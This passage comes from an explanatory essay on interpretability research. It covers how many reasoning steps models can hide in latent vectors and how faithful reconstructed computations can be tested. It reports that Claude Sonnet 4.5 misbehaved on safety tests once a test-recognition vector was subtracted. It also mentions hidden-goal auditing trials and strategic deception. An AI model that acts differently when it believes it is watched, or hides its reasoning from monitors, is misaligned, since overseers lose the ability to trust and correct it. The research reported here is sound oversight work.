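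The vectors did matter on mathematics word problems. The Llama version of CODI solved 56% of them, compared with 30% for a model trained to answer immediately and 59% for one that wrote out its reasoning. One problem is to find how long Carmen spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top readouts of a Coconut model through the unembedding matrix included 30, then 40 and then 70, which are the two products and their sum.

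To check many problems automatically, the researchers started from the answer and worked backward, looking for each number in the expected solution among the ten highest-ranked tokens at an earlier position. Depending on the model, they found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of the correct answers. Some matches could have occurred by chance, because the search covered ten tokens at each of several positions and most problems had several acceptable solutions. So the researchers also developed a method that proposes steps without knowing the expected solution, then changes the numbers in the prompt and checks whether the readouts change to match. This method produced a verified solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

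These results are encouraging for reading such models, but both designs learned from written solutions, with the vectors replacing the written steps, so it isn't surprising that the vectors often follow those steps. A larger model that learned to use its vectors only from whether its answers were correct might organize them differently.

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that GPT-6 Astra, a major commercial model, uses a related design in which part of the model sends activations through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. A block of ten layers used four times gives the model the depth of 40 layers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues responded that the company had limited this looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Astra still writes a chain of thought, so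 the looping mainly affects how much computation it can do between tokens.

### How many steps fit in one pass

The number of steps a model can do in a single pass limits how much reasoning its text can leave out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper limit on this number for Google's Gemma 3 models by counting the longest series of basic operations between one token and the next. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the computer can add both pairs at once and then add the two totals. The limit was 4,490 steps for the smallest model they analyzed and 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

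Most of these operations are routine arithmetic inside the layers, and a single reasoning step may take hundreds of them, so the count is more useful for comparing designs than for measuring how many reasoning steps a model takes. In an ordinary transformer, the count grows with the number of layers but hardly at all with the length of the text. In a model that feeds vectors back into itself, every vector adds another full pass, unless researchers can read the vectors well enough to treat them like text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues propose a related measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They find that in open models it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years, and they want developers to report it for each new model.

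*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) presents a proof that, for tasks whose steps must happen in order, no training method can compress the reasoning into a few tokens or vectors. Adding filler tokens doesn't help either. The result concerns long serial tasks, so it doesn't rule out short hidden calculations such as (4 + 17) * 2 + 7.

In experiments, models often manage far fewer reasoning steps than their depth would allow. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could succeed when one of them was real. So even two steps can be too many, depending on how the model learned the facts.

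Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured the limit with a puzzle whose length they could control. In a three-step puzzle, for example, three chains might start from A: A–B–C–D, A–E–F–G and A–H–I–J. The prompt lists all the links and gives G as the destination, and the model has to name the first stop, E. Every chain has the same length and shape, so the model can only guess unless it follows the links between G and A. The researchers trained each model on puzzles of one length and told it only whether its final answer was right.

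| Model | Most steps solved without writing |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, trained on the puzzle | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, shown examples in the prompt | 7 |

Xu and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4's written reasoning for this test. A model passed at a given length if it did detectably better than chance with at least one number of chains, so it could pass without being reliable. When the researchers trained a model to write out the steps instead, it learned to solve 20-step puzzles after only 20 weight updates.

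The limits seem to be low because a method is hard to discover, not because of the architecture. Models trained directly on puzzles of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step puzzles could solve some puzzles of up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems learned to follow at least 15 steps in a single pass. A model with the right training could therefore leave many more steps out of its text than GPT-5.4's result suggests.

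## Judging whether a reconstructed path is correct

Suppose a researcher claims that a model solves ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 by computing 21, doubling it and adding 7. This explanation is faithful if it matches the computation the model performed. A recording of the forward pass is not enough to determine this, so researchers test what else would have to be true if the explanation were right.

### Predictions on new prompts

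An explanation should hold on prompts that the researcher didn't use to find it. The test has to be one where rival explanations lead to different predictions, and the researcher should write down the prediction before running it. Suppose the model is given ( 5 + 16 ) * 3 + 7. If it does the bracket first, replacing the intermediate result 21 with 22 in its activations should change its answer from 70 to 73. If it multiplies out the bracket, the replacement should not change the answer. The model's answer without the replacement can't distinguish the two methods, because both give 70.

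*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, recommends tests of this kind. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, deleting that direction should make the model comply.

A successful prediction rules out explanations that predicted something else, but an explanation nobody has thought of could make the same prediction. The result also applies only to prompts like those tested, so success on short sums is weak evidence about word problems.

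### Sufficiency and necessity

Researchers can test a whole circuit for sufficiency by switching off everything outside it, and for necessity by switching off the circuit itself. A circuit can pass both tests and still contain parts that make no difference.

A recent essay from Goodfire describes a riddle about *The Lion King* that the open model Qwen3-32B answers with "Scar". The model answered "Simba" after Goodfire's researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, but it still gave "Scar" a probability of 91% when they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is needed.

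Yavuz chose groups of 12 neurons in three small models for similar two-step questions, rather than testing Goodfire's neurons. One question asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, so the model had to get from the tower to France and from France to Paris. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' values with their values from a question whose answer was "France". Replacements like this made the model score the intermediate answer higher than the final one in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing random neurons' values never did.

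A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested all of them. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that switched the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer. Two researchers could therefore have found different sets of neurons, with equally good experimental support, and each thought theirs was the one that mattered. These non-overlapping subsets appeared mostly when the model had been less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

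### Random neurons and untrained networks

The comparison with random neurons shows that interfering with just any 12 neurons would not have had the same effect. Another of Yavuz's experiments shows what this comparison can miss. A small model answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right option's lead in score by 27%, while setting random ones to zero did almost nothing. The effect also appeared on reworded questions and on ten new ones.

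But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' values with their values from other questions about capitals, the lead hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so there was no sign that they helped the model distinguish Paris from Stockholm. The model depended on them, but apparently not for anything specific to the question. Yavuz had to take the replacement values from similar prompts to find this out.

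Researchers can check the method by running it on an untrained network, as Heap and colleagues did when they tested autoencoders on models with random weights. If the method finds an equally convincing explanation there, its success on the trained network is poor evidence that training produced the mechanism the explanation describes.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs because a standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance results. At the usual 5% threshold, 200 comparisons of pure noise produce about ten false positives.

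The paper reports a similar false result in a randomly weighted version of BERT, an early language model. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, but this result disappears after correcting for the number of comparisons. In harder cases, an effect is well above chance but no larger than in a random network, so only comparing the two networks reveals the problem.

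If a method does better on the trained network than on an untrained one, training has contributed something to what the method found. The network may still not use what was found, as with the pizza network's three extra circles.

### Independent methods and known algorithms

If a lens, a probe and an attribution graph all indicate 21, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one method. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the methods could share a mistake. For example, a probe and an activation verbalizer could both recover 4 and 17 from a snapshot and add them, so their agreement on 21 would be weak evidence that the model itself had added them. A readout and an intervention are a better pair because they tend to fail for different reasons.

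Researchers can also try a method on a network whose algorithm they know because somebody built it in. Two tiny networks show how this works. Both take two numbers, a and b, and output 2(a + b) + 7:

first network: s = a + b, output = 2s + 7

second network: u = 2a, v = 2b, output = u + v + 7

The two networks give the same output for every input, but only the first computes a + b as an intermediate step. With inputs of 4 and 17, a method for finding intermediates should therefore report 21 only in the first network. A linear probe would fail this test because it can also get 21 from the second network, where u is 8 and v is 34, by adding half of each.

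A failure like this is strong evidence against using the method alone to establish that a network computed something. Success is weaker evidence for the method, because a hand-built network can be much tidier than a trained one, with no superposition and no parallel routes. The microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied was a more demanding test with a known answer, and standard neuroscience methods did badly on it.

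Researchers can train a known property into a large model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a trial by Marks and colleagues in which some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. This kind of trial is closer to real use, but the organizers know only the goal, not the steps the model takes to pursue it, so they can't use the trial to check whether a reconstructed path is correct.

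### Many explanations of one small network

More than one explanation can pass every test applied. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) borrows a term from statistics to describe this problem, calling an explanation "identifiable" if it is the only one that passes.

They trained small networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. An invented example shows how the same two neurons can fit several of these procedures:

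| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If a researcher counts the first neuron as "on" above 0.5 and the second as "on" above 2.5, the first means "at least one input is 1" and the second means "both inputs are 1". XOR is 1 when the first is on and the second is off. If the researcher swaps the two cutoffs, the neurons swap meanings, and the explanation works just as well. With both cutoffs at 1.5, the neurons copy the two inputs, and XOR is 1 when they differ. The table of activations gives no reason to prefer one of these explanations over the others.

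Méloux and colleagues' main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to test every possible circuit. They ran each circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each of these 85 circuits as logical steps that fit together from input to output. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

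They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that might carry it out. To check a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and compared the outputs. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. The interventions therefore supported two different procedures in the same network, even though interventions usually provide stronger evidence than correlations.

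The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had only one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

Some of these differences may be trivial. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a faithful circuit plus a part that has no effect is another faithful circuit. Circuits therefore can't be unique unless researchers insist on the smallest one, which Adolfi and colleagues showed can be intractable to find. Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that worked, so some of the 85 may be copies of others with extra parts added. But extra parts don't explain why two algorithms could match the same network. Méloux and colleagues also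 doubt that simplicity can settle the choice, since having one more node than its rival doesn't make an explanation obviously wrong.

XOR is unusually easy to explain in several ways because, apart from small amounts of noise, it has only four different inputs, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. Zhong and colleagues could tell the clock method from the pizza method because the two predict different scores across thousands of sums. But the problem also arises beyond logic gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers.

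### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Researchers who match algorithms to networks often let a step of the algorithm correspond to a combination of activations instead of particular neurons. They apply a map that turns the activations into new coordinates, change one coordinate, and convert the result back. The map is usually linear, as it was when Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant". *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

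Under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task can provably be mapped onto any network that solves the task, and the match passes every intervention test of the usual kind. The most important assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activations that would produce it. The others are that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

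In effect, a sufficiently complex map can recover the whole input from a snapshot, run the algorithm itself, and choose activations that make the network give the required answer. This is the same problem as a probe that adds 4 and 17 itself, but it affects interventions as well as readouts.

The proof shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether they could train them. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the task of choosing between two names, such as "Mary" and "John". The algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded the order of the names. With complicated maps, the match was perfect even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, the match in the largest model improved roughly as the model learned the task and was close to perfect only at the end of training.

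The false matches were poor when the test prompts contained none of the names used to train the map. Evidence from interventions is therefore much more convincing if it holds for words, numbers or names that were not used to find the explanation.

There is good evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly, so a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss a real step. But allowing any map may lead the researcher to find steps that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated the map should be, and recommend judging case by case.

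*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of ambiguity. Sometimes the data fit too many explanations, which is the usual problem with probes and autoencoders. Limiting how complicated an explanation can be helps in this case. In other cases, the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour, which is more of a problem for ablations and circuits. More targeted interventions can help separate these mechanisms, and an explanation that names only one may be incomplete rather than false.

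### One task, 7,561 analyses

Two competent researchers can also reach different conclusions about a model because they chose different settings in the same software. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, a single-author preprint, Mahale (2026) measured how often this would happen on one task in one model, again choosing between two names, in GPT-2 Small. The study was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit would be poor documentation if a second analyst would have reported a different one.

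A researcher searching for a circuit has to choose, among other things, how to ablate a connection, which corrupted prompts to use and how to score the result. Mahale took each option from published code and ran 15,840 combinations, following a plan fixed in advance. Fewer than half, 7,561, produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. A fixed program then turned each of these circuits into a short claim about which layers it mainly used and how large it was.

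The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs of analyses. The most common claim, made by 41.1% of analyses, was that the circuit was large and mainly in the early layers. The next, made by 28.5%, was that it was small and mainly in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges. Even among analyses that scored circuits in the same way, 59.4% of pairs made different claims, so agreeing on that one setting would not have solved the problem.

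The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and these differences in size explained much of the disagreement. When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, versus 38.2% for random circuits of equal size. The searches therefore found something real about the model, but different settings still often led to different conclusions.

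These figures probably exaggerate how often careful researchers would disagree about a good explanation. About a third of the usable circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits gave the right answer about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between two names. A researcher would be unlikely to offer such a circuit as an explanation. Mahale planned a replication on a second model but had not yet run it.

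Circuits that look different might also do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, changing the inputs but not the task produced different circuits that were functionally interchangeable. Mahale tested whether this could explain the disagreements by checking which prompts each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed hardly more often than their accuracy alone would predict, so they didn't seem to be interchangeable. Both results could be right, because the first study varied the inputs while Mahale varied the method of analysis.

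### Whether there has to be one explanation

The lack of a unique explanation matters most to researchers who want to reverse-engineer networks completely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a network is well defined. If so, finding several explanations may mean that the tests are too weak. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, which require researchers to account for all of a network's activity and justify whatever their explanation leaves out. Such tests would be useful in practice because two explanations whose predictions match on every prompt tested so far may differ on the next.

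Méloux and colleagues note, however, that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists don't have to decide which is true. The same may apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition, which one can describe with features for sizes and last digits or with positions on a clock. It doesn't apply to the two ways of handling the bracket, because an intervention can distinguish them.

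Nanda's team has largely moved away from complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says this goal still feels far out of reach, partly because of superposition, self-repair and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders. The team now judges partial readings of a network by whether they help with a concrete task. Its main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on a set of safety tests. When researchers subtracted a test-recognition vector from its activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They obtained the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and had only a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals.

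One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that this standard would steer researchers away from fundamental discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that most progress comes from more incremental work. The team doesn't want ambitious reverse-engineering to stop, but thinks researchers should judge it by what it achieves on tasks too. It also acknowledges that a task can be a poor stand-in for the real aim. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. Usefulness is also a different standard from correctness. The 8% result shows that the vector affects behaviour, but it doesn't show what steps the model takes to recognize a test.

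In their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that detailed explanations of large models are feasible. They compare these models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They argue that if a paragraph could explain the behaviour of a model whose weights take up terabytes, a far simpler model could probably have done the same job. Short explanations also leave out the rare cases in which dangerous failures often occur.

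Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the field's record, including a 2023 DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. The researchers spent months finding a group of components that seemed to handle one task, but the components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with patterns across many neurons, and say this approach has already helped make models more honest.

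The argument about size is much stronger against explaining a whole model than against explaining one answer. A model with a trillion weights could still reach 49 by way of 21 and 42, a path that can be described in one sentence. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because a path recovered from one prompt is not guaranteed to hold for another. Nanda's team agrees that progress toward complete explanations has been disappointing, but counts the discovery that models plan ahead and evidence about the causes of bad behaviour as real successes. Hendrycks and Hiscott's preferred approach also needs controls, since a claim that a pattern of activity represents honesty can be wrong in the same ways as a claim about the intermediate value 21.

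For a narrow question, a researcher may not need a unique explanation. If every explanation that survives the tests includes the 21, it is reasonable to conclude that the model uses it, even if those explanations disagree about which neurons do the doubling. How strong that conclusion can be depends on the tests:

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports by itself |
|---|---|
| A lens, probe or description yields 21 | Someone can recover 21 from the snapshot |
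| The same analysis finds less in an untrained network | Training contributed to the result |
| Restoring an activation restores the answer | The activation is enough, given the rest of that run |
| Removing an activation changes the answer | The answer depended on it, under that kind of removal |
| Random changes of equal size have less effect | The effect is specific to the chosen parts, though perhaps not to the concept |
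| Methods with different weaknesses agree | The result is unlikely to be a quirk of one method |
| The method recovers algorithms that somebody built in | The method works on networks like those |
| Changes to an intermediate have the predicted effects on new prompts | The network uses that intermediate on prompts of that kind |
| Named rivals fail tests that the explanation passes | It is the best of the explanations compared |
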